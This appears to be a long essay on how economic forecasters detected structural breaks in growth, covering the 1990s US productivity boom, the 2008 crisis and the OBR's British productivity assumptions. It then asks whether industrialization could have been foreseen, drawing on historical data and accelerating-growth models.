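The Federal Reserve also relied less on faster productivity growth when setting policy than is commonly believed. It raised interest rates in March 1997, and inflation-adjusted rates remained fairly high until late 1998. Furman (2026), in *The real Greenspan lesson for Warsh on inflation*, points out that it raised rates again in June 1999, a month after Greenspan gave a speech crediting productivity with holding inflation down. Greenspan recognised the acceleration early, perhaps within months of its start, but he had not predicted when it would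 begin. One success after at least one false start is weak evidence that he or anyone else could recognise another break as early.

### What information technology contributed

Economists explain a boom like this with growth accounting, which divides growth in output per hour among total factor productivity (TFP), capital per hour (weighted, as in CBO's model, by capital's share of income) and workers' skills. Information technology (IT) can contribute in several ways. Chip and computer makers rapidly became more efficient, which raised TFP directly. Falling computer prices led other firms to buy far more equipment, which raised capital per hour. As a hypothetical example, if income from computers is 3% of national income and the stock of computers per hour worked grows by 20% a year, computers add 0.6 percentage points to productivity growth. Firms may also reorganise around the new equipment,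 and any gain appears as TFP in the industries that use it, often years later.

In 2000 Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, both on the Federal Reserve's staff, attributed about two-thirds of the acceleration to the making and use of IT. Having an explanation as well as the figures may have helped to persuade forecasters that year that the acceleration was real. Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh found that IT's contribution shrank after the crash in technology shares, even though productivity growth rose further, to about 3.2% a year from 2000 to 2005.

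Fernald (2014), in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, found that industries that used IT heavily had a large rise in TFP growth in the early 2000s, when spending on the equipment had already slowed. This would be expected if the gains from reorganisation were delayed. On this account, the boom was largely a one-off gain that took most of a decade to arrive. Output per hour that grows at 3% a year for eight and a half years ends up about 13% higher than if it had grown at 1.5%.

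Forecasters in 2003 could not have used growth accounting to predict when that gain would end. It shows which sources of growth are currently large, but forecasters still have to guess how long each will last. Greenspan had acknowledged this uncertainty in a 2000 speech, saying that people in 2010 might look back on either a once-in-a-century acceleration of innovation or just another speculative bubble, though neither description quite fits what followed.

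### The end of the boom

Fernald's statistical tests date the end of the boom to the last quarter of 2003 if output is measured by spending, and to early 2006 if it is measured by income. Either way, productivity growth slowed before the recession that began at the end of 2007, and over the decade to the end of 2013 it was close to its 1973–95 pace.

Forecasters were still becoming more optimistic when the slowdown began. The SPF projection of 2.6% in February 2004 was the highest since at least 1995. In January 2005 CBO raised its projection of TFP growth by about a tenth of a point, to 1.3% a year. Revisions had by then roughly halved the TFP acceleration of the late 1990s, but strong growth from 2001 to 2004 had pulled the estimated trend up. In *Analytical Perspectives*, a volume of the budget it published in early 2005, the White House expected growth to slow from the "torrid pace" of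 recent years but to remain strong.

Econbrowser (2007) reported that the SPF projection had fallen to 2.20% by February 2007, from 2.44% a year earlier. The administration was still forecasting 2.6% a year for the next six years. All of these forecasters expected growth to slow from 3% or more, but they underestimated the slowdown. If growth averages 1.5% for ten years when forecasters expected 2.44%, output per hour ends up about 9% lower than they projected.

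A few people noticed early that productivity growth was slowing. Baker pointed out that productivity had grown only 1.5% a year over two and a half years, and asked whether the upturn that began in 1995 was over. The Federal Reserve projected output growth of 2.5% to 2.75% for 2008. The American Prospect calculated that, with the labour force growing by about 1%, this implied similarly slow productivity growth of 1.5% to 1.75%. Fernald, Thipphavong and Trehan raised the question at the San Francisco Fed in April 2007 in *Will Fast Productivity Growth Persist?*, observing that nobody had predicted earlier shifts in the trend and that few had recognised them until years afterwards. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh also noted signs of a slowdown in 2008.

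These warnings did not settle the matter, partly because the early figures were again wrong, this time by being too high. Fernald found that almost every revision after 2005 lowered the path of productivity, and that until the 2010 revision productivity appeared to have risen strongly throughout the recession. In September 2010, about six years after the boom had ended, Wilson (2010), in *Is the recent productivity boom over?*, looked at the sources of recent growth and judged a sharp slowdown unlikely. A statistical model that James Kahn and Robert Rich published in 2013 estimated that the probability of being in a low-growth period was close to 100% by early 2005, but they used later data.

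Fernald first circulated his paper in 2012, at least six years after any of his dates for the break, and it still met resistance when he published a revised version in 2014. DeLong, a Berkeley economist, disputed Fernald's reading of the evidence that July. In September he wrote that he was "slowly, hesitantly, and unwillingly" concluding that he had to revise his beliefs about technological change (DeLong 2014).

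## What did forecasters miss in 2008 and in the years after it?

American productivity growth was already slowing when the financial crisis of 2008 began, but few forecasters had noticed. Almost none expected the deep recession that followed. They then spent years predicting that growth would return to its old trend, in the United States and, for much longer, in Britain. Most public criticism of economists was for missing the recession. The mistaken predictions of a return to trend are more relevant to structural breaks, because forecasters kept making them long after everyone knew about the crisis.

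### Forecasts for 2008 and 2009

In October 2007, research staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York expected the American economy to grow by 2.6% over 2008. It shrank by 3.3%, according to the figures available four years later. *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession* (Potter, 2011) compares this 5.9-percentage-point error with those of public and private forecasters from 1986 to 2006, a calm period in which about 70% of comparable forecasts came within 1.3 points of the outcome. The staff's unemployment forecast was even worse relative to past errors. In April 2008 they underestimated the unemployment rate at the end of 2009 by 4.4 percentage points, or more than six million people, when about 70% of such errors had been below 0.7 points.

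Other forecasters did no better. In November 2007, respondents to the Survey of Professional Forecasters expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% in 2008. The IMF had forecast 1.9% in October 2007. By the same measure, the change from one year's average to the next, output was roughly flat in 2008 and fell by nearly 3% in 2009. In October 2008, weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the IMF still expected the United States to grow very slightly in 2009. According to an account in Financial Advisor of research by Lansing and Pyle, the Federal Reserve's policymakers kept forecasting growth for 2008 as the crisis unfolded, cut their forecasts for 2009 only after that year had begun, and then cut them too far.

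A central forecast can be wrong even if the forecaster sees the danger, so the chance that the New York staff gave to a deep recession is a fairer test. Output fell by about 5% in the worst four quarters, but the staff did not put the chance of such a fall above 15% until November 2008. Robert Barro, a Harvard economist who advised the bank, pointed out that American share prices had fallen about as far as share prices in countries that suffered depressions. Taking that into account raised the chance to about 50%.

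Forecasters also had poor information about the present. The committee that dates American recessions took eleven months to announce that one had begun in December 2007. CBO did not know this when it warned in January 2008 that growth could be weaker than it expected if banks cut their lending more severely. In January 2009 the official figures showed output shrinking at an annual rate of 0.5% in the third quarter of 2008. Statisticians have since revised that rate to 1.9%. Potter accepted that the growth forecasts look less bad against the first published figures. But statisticians barely revise the unemployment rate, and the unemployment forecast missed by more.

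### How often forecasters see a recession coming

Forecasters normally miss recessions. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) collected growth forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. The forecasts came from the IMF and from private forecasters, whose average forecast they call the consensus. They counted any year in which a country's GDP fell as a recession, which gave them 153 recessions.

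| Forecast made in | Recessions the consensus missed | Recessions the IMF missed | Consensus too high by (percentage points, average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 147 | 5.9 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 136 | 4.8 |
| April of the same year | 69 | 72 | 2.0 |
| October of the same year | 35 | 40 | 0.4 |

In April of the preceding year, the consensus predicted five of the 153 recessions and another eight that did not happen. Forecasters usually began to cut their forecasts around the middle of the year before a recession, but by far too little. The consensus forecast for US growth in 2009 was about 3% in January 2008 and took two years to fall to about −3%.

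Ahir and Loungani, in *There Will Be Growth in the Spring*, counted 62 national recessions in 2008 and 2009, and consensus forecasts had predicted none of them by September of the year before. In September 2009, when the slump was already evident, forecasters predicted recessions in eight countries for 2010 and were right about three. The few recessions the IMF predicted early were in places such as Equatorial Guinea, Papua New Guinea and Nauru. The economist Andrew Brigden told BNN Bloomberg (2019) that since 1988 the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead.

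An and colleagues found that forecasters missed booms in much the same way as recessions. Even in December of a boom year, their forecasts for that year were about 1.5 percentage points too low. This is some evidence against the explanation that forecasters see trouble but keep quiet because a false alarm would hurt them more than a correct call would help. They would risk little by predicting a boom in a year that is almost over. A more likely reason for the misses is that forecasters use models in which growth returns to its usual rate, whether it has risen or fallen.

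### What the official reviews found

Potter blamed the New York Fed's failure on gaps in its analysis. Staff who had studied house prices found no convincing evidence that prices were too high, and Potter thought "convincing" was too strict a standard for such a large risk. The bank had also done little work on new kinds of mortgage finance, partly because its economists assumed that markets were efficient. Until 2008 they did not see how badly trouble in the financial system would hurt the rest of the economy, or how that damage would then weaken the financial system further. Potter considered the biggest failure to be complacency after two decades in which stabilizing the economy had seemed easy. *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession* (Ng and Tambalotti, 2012) tries to measure how far those calm decades had made such a recession look nearly impossible.

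The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, overestimated growth in both the slump and the recovery. Between 2007 and 2012, its May forecasts for the following year were 1.4 percentage points too high on average, CFO reported. The OECD's own review, *OECD Forecasts During and After the Financial Crisis*, found larger errors in countries that traded more and had more foreign banks. During the recovery, OECD economists repeatedly assumed that the euro area's debt crisis would stabilise or ease. Growth fell short of the forecasts in the European countries where government borrowing costs rose above the assumed levels. The review also found errors of similar size after the first oil shock of the 1970s.

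In Britain, the Bank of England asked David Stockton, a former research director at the Federal Reserve, to examine its forecasts. Stockton reported in November 2012 that they had become noticeably worse since the crisis and were slightly worse than those of outside forecasters. The Bank's forecasts had persistently been too high for growth and too low for inflation. In the speech *Forecast errors* (2013), Broadbent, a member of the committee that makes the Bank's forecasts, quoted Stockton's suspicion that the forecasting process itself might be causing some inertia.

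Most forecasters concluded that they should watch financial markets more closely, according to the OBR's *External agencies forecast evaluations*. This was sensible, but it addressed the cause of the 2008 recession, and the next two large shocks to the British economy were a pandemic and a jump in energy prices.

### Who gave warning, and of what

A few economists had warned of serious financial trouble. In 2003 Claudio Borio and William White of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, argued that low inflation could hide dangerous rises in debt and asset prices, and that central banks that watched only inflation would react too late. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, told a conference of central bankers that pay in finance rewarded managers for taking risks that rarely went wrong but could be disastrous when they did. He warned that banks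 might stop lending to one another if they lost confidence, and that a full-blown crisis could follow. The same year Robert Shiller of Yale wrote that a fall in house prices could bankrupt households and then financial institutions, and might lead to a worldwide recession.

These warnings described what later happened well, but only as a possibility and without a date. A bank supervisor could have used them, for instance by making banks hold more capital, but they were much less useful to someone who had to publish a growth figure for 2008. Potter also credits Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, with judging the risk of a very bad outcome much better than most professional forecasters. As early as 1997, William Dudley and Edward McKelvey had argued in a Goldman Sachs paper that long expansions encourage debt and complacency, which make the next recession worse. All of these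 warnings concerned finance and recessions, and none was a forecast that productivity would grow slowly for the next decade and a half.

### Would a crisis that everyone expected still happen?

Queen Elizabeth asked economists why nobody had seen the crisis coming. One possible answer is that nobody could have. If a trusted forecaster announced in June that a bank would fail in October, depositors would withdraw their money right away, and either the bank would fail in June or regulators would rescue it. The forecast would be wrong in both cases. Broadbent made the related point that we only observe the crises people did not foresee, because they would have taken steps to prevent the others.

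This argument has some force, because a warning that works leaves no crisis to count, so a list of missed crises understates how useful warnings can be. But Broadbent called it an incomplete answer, and it excuses forecasters less than it seems to. If warnings can help people limit the damage, forecasters have more reason to look for warning signs. The argument also depends on panic or prevention, which matter far less in an ordinary recession. Yet when An and colleagues left out recessions that followed currency or debt crises, they found that forecasters did about as badly.

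The argument that predicting a collapse could avert it or bring it forward does not excuse slow revision after the crisis. By 2010 the collapse had already happened, so no forecast could prevent it or change its timing. Expecting slow productivity growth does not avert it either. Firms that expect slow growth will probably invest less, which would make the forecast more accurate. The argument therefore does not excuse a forecaster who overestimated British productivity in 2015.

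### The long reduction in American potential output

American forecasters had long relied on the textbook view that after a recession the economy "will gain back what was lost", as Barry Bosworth put it to Tuttle (2014) in *Is Recession Damage Permanent?* Bosworth added that academics were starting to think this time was different. CBO allowed for some permanent damage soon after the recession, but it still lowered its estimate of potential output repeatedly.

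By February 2014, CBO's projection of potential output for 2017 was 7.3% lower than the one it had made in January 2007, according to the agency's summary in beSpacific's *Revisions to CBO's Projection of Potential Output Since 2007*. This took about $1.5 trillion off the expected size of the economy. The total reduction later reached about 9%, and Brookings' *The bad news in the CBO report* attributed roughly half of it to trends that had begun before the recession. CBO made the later cuts partly because it had expected productivity to rebound as the economy recovered, but that didn't happen.

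The reduction looks larger when measured from 2005, when CBO was most optimistic about productivity. CEPR's *CBO keeps revising down potential GDP* compared CBO's 2005 and 2015 estimates for nonfarm businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the economy. In 2005 CBO expected their potential output to grow 3.43% a year from 2000 to 2015. In 2015 it estimated 2.45%, which left potential output at the end of the period about 13% lower than CBO had projected in 2005.

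These cuts changed the explanation for the weak recovery. In the three years after the recession, American output grew by nearly 9 percentage points less than in the average recovery since the Second World War. CBO attributed about two-thirds of that difference to slower growth in potential output and the rest to an economy that was still depressed.

Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ulate (2018), in *The Cyclical Sensitivity in Estimates of Potential Output*, doubted that such estimates could support this conclusion. They traced how official estimates of potential output responded to events that economists can identify separately, such as unexpected changes in interest rates. A change in interest rates affects output only temporarily, so it should not affect estimates of potential output, but the estimates gradually moved in the same direction as output. After a change in productivity, which does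 last, the estimates caught up gradually over several years. A weighted average of recent output growth, which takes no account of what caused that growth, reproduced both patterns almost perfectly. The results were similar for the Federal Reserve, CBO, the IMF and the OECD.

If estimates of potential output are in practice averages of recent output, any long slump will lower them, whether or not the economy's capacity has changed. Coibion and colleagues used methods that try to separate lasting from temporary changes, and estimated that American output was 5% to 10% further below potential in early 2017 than in early 2007. They thought the Federal Reserve risked underestimating slack, the opposite of its mistake in the 1970s.

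Later events partly supported them. Unemployment fell to 3.5% in 2019 without much inflation, so the economy probably did have some spare capacity in 2017. But productivity growth had slowed before the crisis and stayed low, so at least part of the reduction was right. CBO apparently recognised a real break in productivity late and may also have treated some of the slump as permanent, both errors that a slow-moving average produces.

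### Britain's missing rebound

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which began work two years after the crisis, forecasts productivity five years ahead. British output per hour had grown by a little over 2% a year in the decade before the crisis, and for years the OBR forecast that growth would return to about that rate.

| Output per hour in Britain | % a year |
|---|---|
| Actual growth, 1998–2007 | 2.1 |
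| Actual growth, 2010–2019 | 0.6 |
| Actual growth, 2020–2024 | 0.4 |
| OBR's medium-term assumption, mid-2010s | about 2.2 |
| OBR's medium-term assumption, March 2025 | 1.3 |
| OBR's medium-term assumption, November 2025 | 1.0 |

If output per hour grows by 2.2% a year, it rises by 11.5% over five years. At 0.6% a year it rises by 3%, so a forecast that used the higher rate throughout would end up about 8% too high. The OBR's forecasts usually started lower and climbed towards the higher rate, which made the errors somewhat smaller. *Trend setters* (Christensen and Thwaites, 2025) plots successive forecasts on one chart, and the lines repeatedly rise above what actually happened.

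The OBR made its biggest single cut to assumed trend productivity growth in November 2017, when it gave more weight to the years since the crisis. The cut was 0.5 percentage points according to the OBR, or 0.6 according to Christensen and Thwaites. In March 2020 the OBR lowered the assumption by another 0.1 points, citing continued weak growth and Brexit. In March 2025 it acknowledged that its past forecasts for trend productivity had been too optimistic (OBR, 2025).

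The OBR had some reason to keep expecting productivity growth to recover. Sudden falls in productivity had usually been followed by some return to the earlier path, and after 2008 there was nearly always a recent shock to blame. Once the financial crisis was too long ago to explain weak growth, there was the pandemic, and then the energy price shock of 2022. The data sometimes supported the OBR's view as well. Early figures after the pandemic seemed to show productivity growth rising towards its assumption, but the rise disappeared when statisticians revised the figures.

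By then the OBR had settled on a compromise, assuming that growth would return to roughly halfway between its averages before and after the crisis. The only obvious justification for this rule is uncertainty about whether the slump was temporary or the trend had changed, and neither possibility would have produced growth at the halfway rate. The case for an even split also weakened each year, because each year of slow growth was further evidence that the trend had changed.

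The OBR abandoned the compromise in November 2025. Its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) explained that productivity growth had stayed weak several years after the pandemic and the energy shock, and a decade and a half after the financial crisis, so a rapid rebound had become less likely. The OBR now attributed more of the weakness to lasting causes. Trade had grown quickly as a share of the economy until the mid-2000s but had stagnated since 2008. Finance, manufacturing and information technology were contributing less than they once had, and an ageing population was moving more workers into health and social care, where measured productivity is relatively low.

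Most of these causes were years old. The OBR lowered its assumption mainly because the rebound it expected had not arrived, not because it had found a new reason for slow growth. The latest figures did not make the cut necessary either. Official data showed output per hour falling by 0.5% in the year to mid-2025, but Christensen and Thwaites thought the survey behind those figures had overstated the rise in employment. Using tax records, they estimated that productivity had grown by 1.6%. They still considered a cut overdue, because one good year was weak evidence about the trend and, outside the pandemic, productivity growth had not averaged more than 1% over any five-year period since 2008. They calculated that if the OBR gave the post-crisis decade a weight of 70% instead of half, its assumption would be 1.0%. The OBR adopted that figure six weeks later.

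### Was the delay reasonable?

The best argument for waiting before revising the trend is that growth figures are noisy. Broadbent found that twenty organisations forecasting British growth a year ahead had anticipated only 30% to 40% of its usual variation. With so much noise, a bad model often beats a good one by luck. In one of Broadbent's simulations, a model that doubled the true effect of an economic variable beat the correct model more than 40% of the time, and it took about thirty years of data to have a good chance of telling them apart. By that standard, a forecaster who changed the trend after five bad years would have very little evidence for doing so.

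But this result holds only if neither model is wrong on average, as Broadbent noted in a footnote to the speech. If one were, its forecasts would have a persistent bias and the difference would show up sooner. Broadbent assumed that forecasters fit their models to the past average, but this does not prevent bias once the average has changed. If errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, seven in a row should fall on the same side only about once in 64 attempts. A forecaster therefore needs far less than thirty years to suspect that a trend has fallen by three-quarters.

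The OBR's revisions also suggest that each of its cuts to forecast productivity growth was too small. When forecasters make full use of what they know, their next revision is as likely to be up as down. The OBR mostly revised down, and it counts five earlier forecasts that cut cumulative productivity growth by at least about as much as the November 2025 forecast did. Nordhaus noticed the same habit in other forecasters in 1987 and described it as breaking bad news to themselves slowly.

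The OBR generally defends its forecasts by saying that they assume no new shocks. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) acknowledges that shocks are "inevitable and often large", but also describes the central forecast as the middle of the range of possible outcomes. A forecast that assumes no shocks can be in the middle of that range only if good and bad shocks roughly balance. Since 2008 the large shocks have mostly been bad for growth, so forecasts that left them out have been too optimistic. That would explain some of the errors of the 2020s. It explains much less about the years from 2010 to 2019, when productivity grew by only 0.6% a year even though there was no shock on the scale of the financial crisis or the pandemic.

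Errors in productivity forecasts can have a large effect on forecasts of the public finances. In November 2025 the OBR forecast a £22 billion surplus on the government's day-to-day budget in 2029–30. If productivity instead grew by 0.5% a year, the government would have a £6 billion deficit. The OBR presented this as its downside scenario, although 0.5% was about the average rate since the crisis.

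## Could industrialization have been predicted from the data of its time?

The breaks of the past half-century changed growth by a percentage point or two, in countries that already had national accounts. Industrialization was a much larger change, and it began before anyone in Britain regularly measured national output. Britain did not hold its first census until 1801. In 1780 the philosopher Richard Price argued that England's population had fallen since 1688, although it had grown by more than a third.

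There are no growth forecasts from the eighteenth century to evaluate, but the leading economists of the time wrote about how far growth could go, and most expected it to end. A modern statistician would probably have done little better. By 1800, total output was growing faster than before, but output per person was not, even in historians' later reconstructions.

### What the classical economists expected

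Adam Smith explained in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) how dividing work into specialised tasks makes workers more productive. But he thought that a country could become only as rich as its soil, climate and situation allowed, and that wages and profits would both be low once it reached that limit. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that unchecked population grows much faster than the food supply, so population growth would cancel any gain in living standards. Stutz points out in *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth* that Malthus was writing just as nearly two centuries of accelerating population growth were beginning.

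David Ricardo argued in 1817 that economic growth would eventually stop. As population grows, farmers have to cultivate poorer land, where an extra worker produces less food. Food prices and rents rise, employers have to pay higher wages so that workers can eat, and profits fall until nobody has a reason to invest. Ricardo thought better machinery could delay this outcome but not prevent it.

In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, Wrigley (2010) argues that the classical economists reasoned well about an economy bound by land. In such an economy, nearly all energy comes from a fixed amount of land, as food for workers, fodder for horses and wood for fires. England was still close to this in 1560. The classical economists missed how far coal was changing the English economy. Coal needs hardly any land, and the steam engine let it replace muscle as well as firewood. *When Did Growth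 Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021), a study of English productivity since 1250, reproduces Wrigley's estimates of energy use.

| Energy use in England and Wales, petajoules | 1560 | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 7 | 84 | 141 | 409 | 1,689 |
| Everything else | 58 | 85 | 90 | 108 | 146 |
| Coal's share | 11% | 50% | 61% | 79% | 92% |

The classical economists knew that coal was widely used but did not infer that it could drive industrialization. Coal already supplied half of the country's energy in 1700 and almost four-fifths when Malthus was writing. Smith noticed that British manufacturing had settled mainly in the coal districts, but he thought this was because cheap fuel kept workers warm and so kept their wages down.

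Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates suggest that the classical mechanism was real but weak. In their model, the wage that the economy tends towards in the long run is

log wage = μ / (α × γ) + a constant,

where μ is productivity growth, α is the importance of land in production and γ is how strongly population growth responds to income. They found that doubling incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, so productivity growth could keep wages well above subsistence for centuries. With land as important as it was before industrialization, productivity growth of 6% a decade would eventually have raised wages about fourfold. With land as unimportant as it had become by 1860, the same growth would have raised them about nineteenfold. Ricardo's limit was there, but it moved a long way as coal replaced land.

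A few writers disagreed with the pessimists. The Marquis de Condorcet and William Godwin expected reason and science to keep improving human life without limit, and Malthus wrote his essay largely to refute them. They were closer to the truth about living standards, but they argued for progress in general more than they explained where the extra output would come from. Thomas Macaulay was more specific. In 1830 he imagined the Britain of 1930 with fifty million people, better fed and housed than those of his own day, with machines in every house and no travel except by steam. He added that many people would think such a prophecy insane. The population figure was nearly right for Britain and Ireland together. But Macaulay was writing after growth had begun to accelerate, and he correctly extended a trend he could already see rather than foreseeing the break.

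### What a statistician would have found

Nobody could have calculated GDP in 1800, so any test has to use figures that historians compiled much later, which gives a hypothetical statistician of the time a large advantage. Even so, successive revisions have made the Industrial Revolution look less sudden. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output per person grew by about 1.1% a year from 1780 to 1801 and 1.6% from 1801 to 1831. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered the growth estimates in the 1980s, and Crafts's figures for the same periods were about 0.35% and 0.5%. Cotton and iron had grown very fast, but they were a smaller part of the economy than the older estimates implied.

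In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2016) used newer estimates that go back to 1270. They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of output, so that the slope of each line is a growth rate, and allowed the slope to change at a few dates. The table compares their results with those of Bouscasse and colleagues, who estimated total factor productivity (TFP).

| Measure | Estimated by | Break | Growth before, % a year | Growth after, % a year |
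|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | Bouscasse and colleagues | 1600 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| TFP | Bouscasse and colleagues | 1810 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Output per person | Crafts and Mills | 1663 | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| Output per person | Crafts and Mills | 1707 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| Output per person | Crafts and Mills | 1822 | 0.27 | 1.03 |
| Total output | Crafts and Mills | 1781 | 0.60 | 2.04 |
| Industrial output | Crafts and Mills | 1781 | 0.67 | 2.66 |

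Output per person grew quickly in the late seventeenth century, but its growth fell by two-thirds after 1707. For a statistician working in 1750, the obvious forecast would be that the period of fast growth had ended. By 1800, growth in total output had been accelerating for about twenty years, but so had population growth, and output per person was still growing at about 0.3% a year. Those figures would have been consistent with Malthus's theory.

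Growth was also slow by modern standards after it accelerated, at about 1% a year. In Crafts and Mills's figures, output per person typically differs from a one-year-ahead forecast by about 5.5%, partly because harvests varied so much. Ten years of growth at the new rate of 1.03% instead of the old 0.27% raised output per person by only about 8%, so one or two bad years could hide the whole gain. If the years after 1822 were as noisy as the rest of the series, the estimated growth rate would have had a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points after twenty years of data and about 0.4 after thirty. The actual change was about 0.8 points, so a careful statistician could not have been reasonably sure of it until about 1850. An AI-driven acceleration need not start so gradually.

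The result is similar for the earlier acceleration. Someone following the data from 1663 onward would have become reasonably confident in the 1690s that it was under way, about a decade before it ended.

Crafts and Mills also tried a smoothing method that doesn't require choosing break dates. They estimated that growth in output per person peaked at about 1.25% a year in the mid-nineteenth century, but the margins of error were so wide that no difference in trend growth between periods was statistically significant. The margins grew rapidly at both ends of the data, and they left those years out of their charts. Forecasters always work at the end of the data, where the method is least reliable.

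### Why the dates disagree

Some of the disagreement about dates comes from measuring different things. Total output can accelerate because there are more people, which is why its break comes about forty years before the break in output per person. Industrial output can accelerate while farming, still a large part of the economy, grows at much the same rate as before. Pereira (2010), in *Localized or generalized growth*, tested industries separately and found that output accelerated in most of them, not just in cotton and iron.

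The break dates also depend on the method. Crafts and Mills chose theirs for output per person by eye, starting from historians' accounts of the period. In a 2013 study, David Greasley and two colleagues allowed exactly two breaks in a series that ran to 2011, and dated them to 1582 and 1853. Those two breaks had to cover more than seven centuries, and neither fell in what most people would call the Industrial Revolution.

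Greasley and Les Oxley had earlier looked for a change in how long shocks to industrial output lasted, rather than in its growth rate. In 1994 they argued that shocks had permanent effects between 1780 and 1851, while at other times output returned to its old path. This matters to a forecaster because the best forecast after a bad year is a recovery if shocks fade, but growth from the new, lower level if they last. Crafts and Mills replied that the shocks only appeared permanent because Greasley and Oxley had fitted a straight trend to a period in which growth first rose and then fell. With a curved trend, the shocks faded in this period too. Crafts and Mills thought the Industrial Revolution stood out for its fast growth in industrial output, not for any change in how long shocks lasted.

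Bouscasse and colleagues inferred productivity from wages and population, which are among the best-recorded series for these centuries. Their simplest version uses the relation

log wage = a constant + log productivity − α × log labour.

With a fixed amount of land, each additional worker produces less, so wages fall as the population rises. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, before and after the Black Death of 1348, gives an α of 0.7, which means that a 10% rise in population lowers wages by about 7%. If the population rises by 10% and wages stay the same, productivity must therefore have risen by about 7%. England had almost the same wages and population in 1630 as in 1300, so its productivity had hardly changed. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, so productivity must have been rising too.

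They estimated the date of this first break but imposed the one in 1810. The estimated date is uncertain. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that the break came before 1640 is 60%, and before 1680 it is 73%. Productivity growth after 1810 is 19% a decade in that version, but only 5% once the model allows for more capital and the declining importance of land, because those two changes then account for more of the same boom.

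Revisions have also changed the estimates. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) puts productivity growth at 4% a decade between 1600 and 1810. Bouscasse and colleagues (2023) put it at 3% up to 1760, and Bouscasse and colleagues (2025) put it at 2%. A rival series by the economic historian Gregory Clark shows productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues found that an error in one version of that series had created a false drop of about 22% between the 1540s and the 1550s, which would take more than a century to recover at 2% growth a decade.

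Testing more series would not have helped a statistician of the time much, because many would have shown breaks and it would have been hard to tell which one mattered. *Revolutionary change and structural breaks*, a study of British wages and prices from 1264 to 1913, found breaks in nearly half the series it examined and linked them more closely to earlier changes in commerce and farming than to the Industrial Revolution.

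### Models in which growth accelerates

Growth in world output has clearly become faster over thousands of years. A forecaster who expected this acceleration to continue might have predicted something like industrialization, even without knowing about steam power.

The economist Robin Hanson treats history as a series of growth modes. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he described each mode as a period in which the economy doubles at a steady rate until a much faster mode takes over. In a fuller version from 2000, the modes are hunting, farming and industry. The faster mode starts so small that for a long time it barely affects total output.

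Wrigley's energy figures suggest that a forecaster in 1700 could in principle have come fairly close to predicting energy use in 1850 by projecting coal separately. From 1560 to 1700, coal use grew by about 1.8% a year and all other energy use by about 0.3%. Extending total energy use at its average growth rate gives about 470 petajoules in 1850. Extending coal and everything else separately gives about 1,350, much closer to the actual 1,835. But the forecaster would have had to know to single out coal, and other sources were growing quickly too. Wind power grew sevenfold from 1560 to 1700 but still supplied only about 1% of the country's energy in 1850.

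Hanson's model also gives very loose forecasts, because there have been so few growth modes to learn from. In 1998 Hanson thought the world economy might enter a new mode within about fifty years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. By 2000 he had shortened the doubling time to weeks and extended the deadline to "within the next century", in a passage quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*.

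David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, built a model in which growth accelerates smoothly instead of in steps. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts from an equation that, put informally, is

growth rate = s × Yᴮ + δ + random shocks,

where Y is world output, s is a constant and δ allows for a steady gain or loss. If B is zero, growth is constant on average. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, perhaps because more people have more ideas and everyone can use them.

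Using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55. Leaving aside δ and the shocks, each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by almost half, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If the next doubling took 13 years, the one after that 9, and so on, output would become infinite in about 40 years. This is called hyperbolic growth. Roodman's full model gives a median date of 2047 for the explosion. Roodman takes this as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, rather than as a literal prediction of infinite output.

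Because the model includes random shocks, it can be used to estimate how unlikely the Industrial Revolution was. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plainer account of the same work, Roodman fitted the model only to data through 1700 and then simulated many possible paths to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, so the model gave about a one in twenty chance of output that high. Roodman then added the 1820 figure and tested 1870, and repeated the process for 1913. Both results were above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, the chance of three results in a row above that level would be about one in a thousand. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth had broken with the past, even compared with a model in which growth normally accelerates.

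Since about 1960 the error has gone the other way, with world output growing more slowly than the model predicts.

A one-in-twenty chance is still much higher than Malthus or Ricardo would have given. A forecaster who had this model in 1700 would have expected growth to accelerate at some point and would have considered a boom by 1820 unlikely but possible. However, the model is very little help in predicting timing. When Roodman ran it forward from 10,000 BCE, one simulated history took off before 3000 BCE and others had still not taken off by 5000 CE. Forecasters also could not have used the model much before 1700. When Roodman fitted it only to data from before about 1500, the estimation often failed because there were too few observations.

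### Guesswork and hindsight

Most of the early figures in these models are educated guesses. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled many of the population figures, jokingly admitted that they had occasionally pulled numbers "out of the sky." For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplied an estimated population of four million by a subsistence income of $400 a year. For many dates before 1500, he filled gaps in the income figures by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. The Black Death is an awkward case for that assumption. Roodman's figure for world income per person falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, but historians think that average income in Europe rose after the plague, and English real wages certainly did. Roodman took his margins of error from a historical database, and they are 25% either way for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

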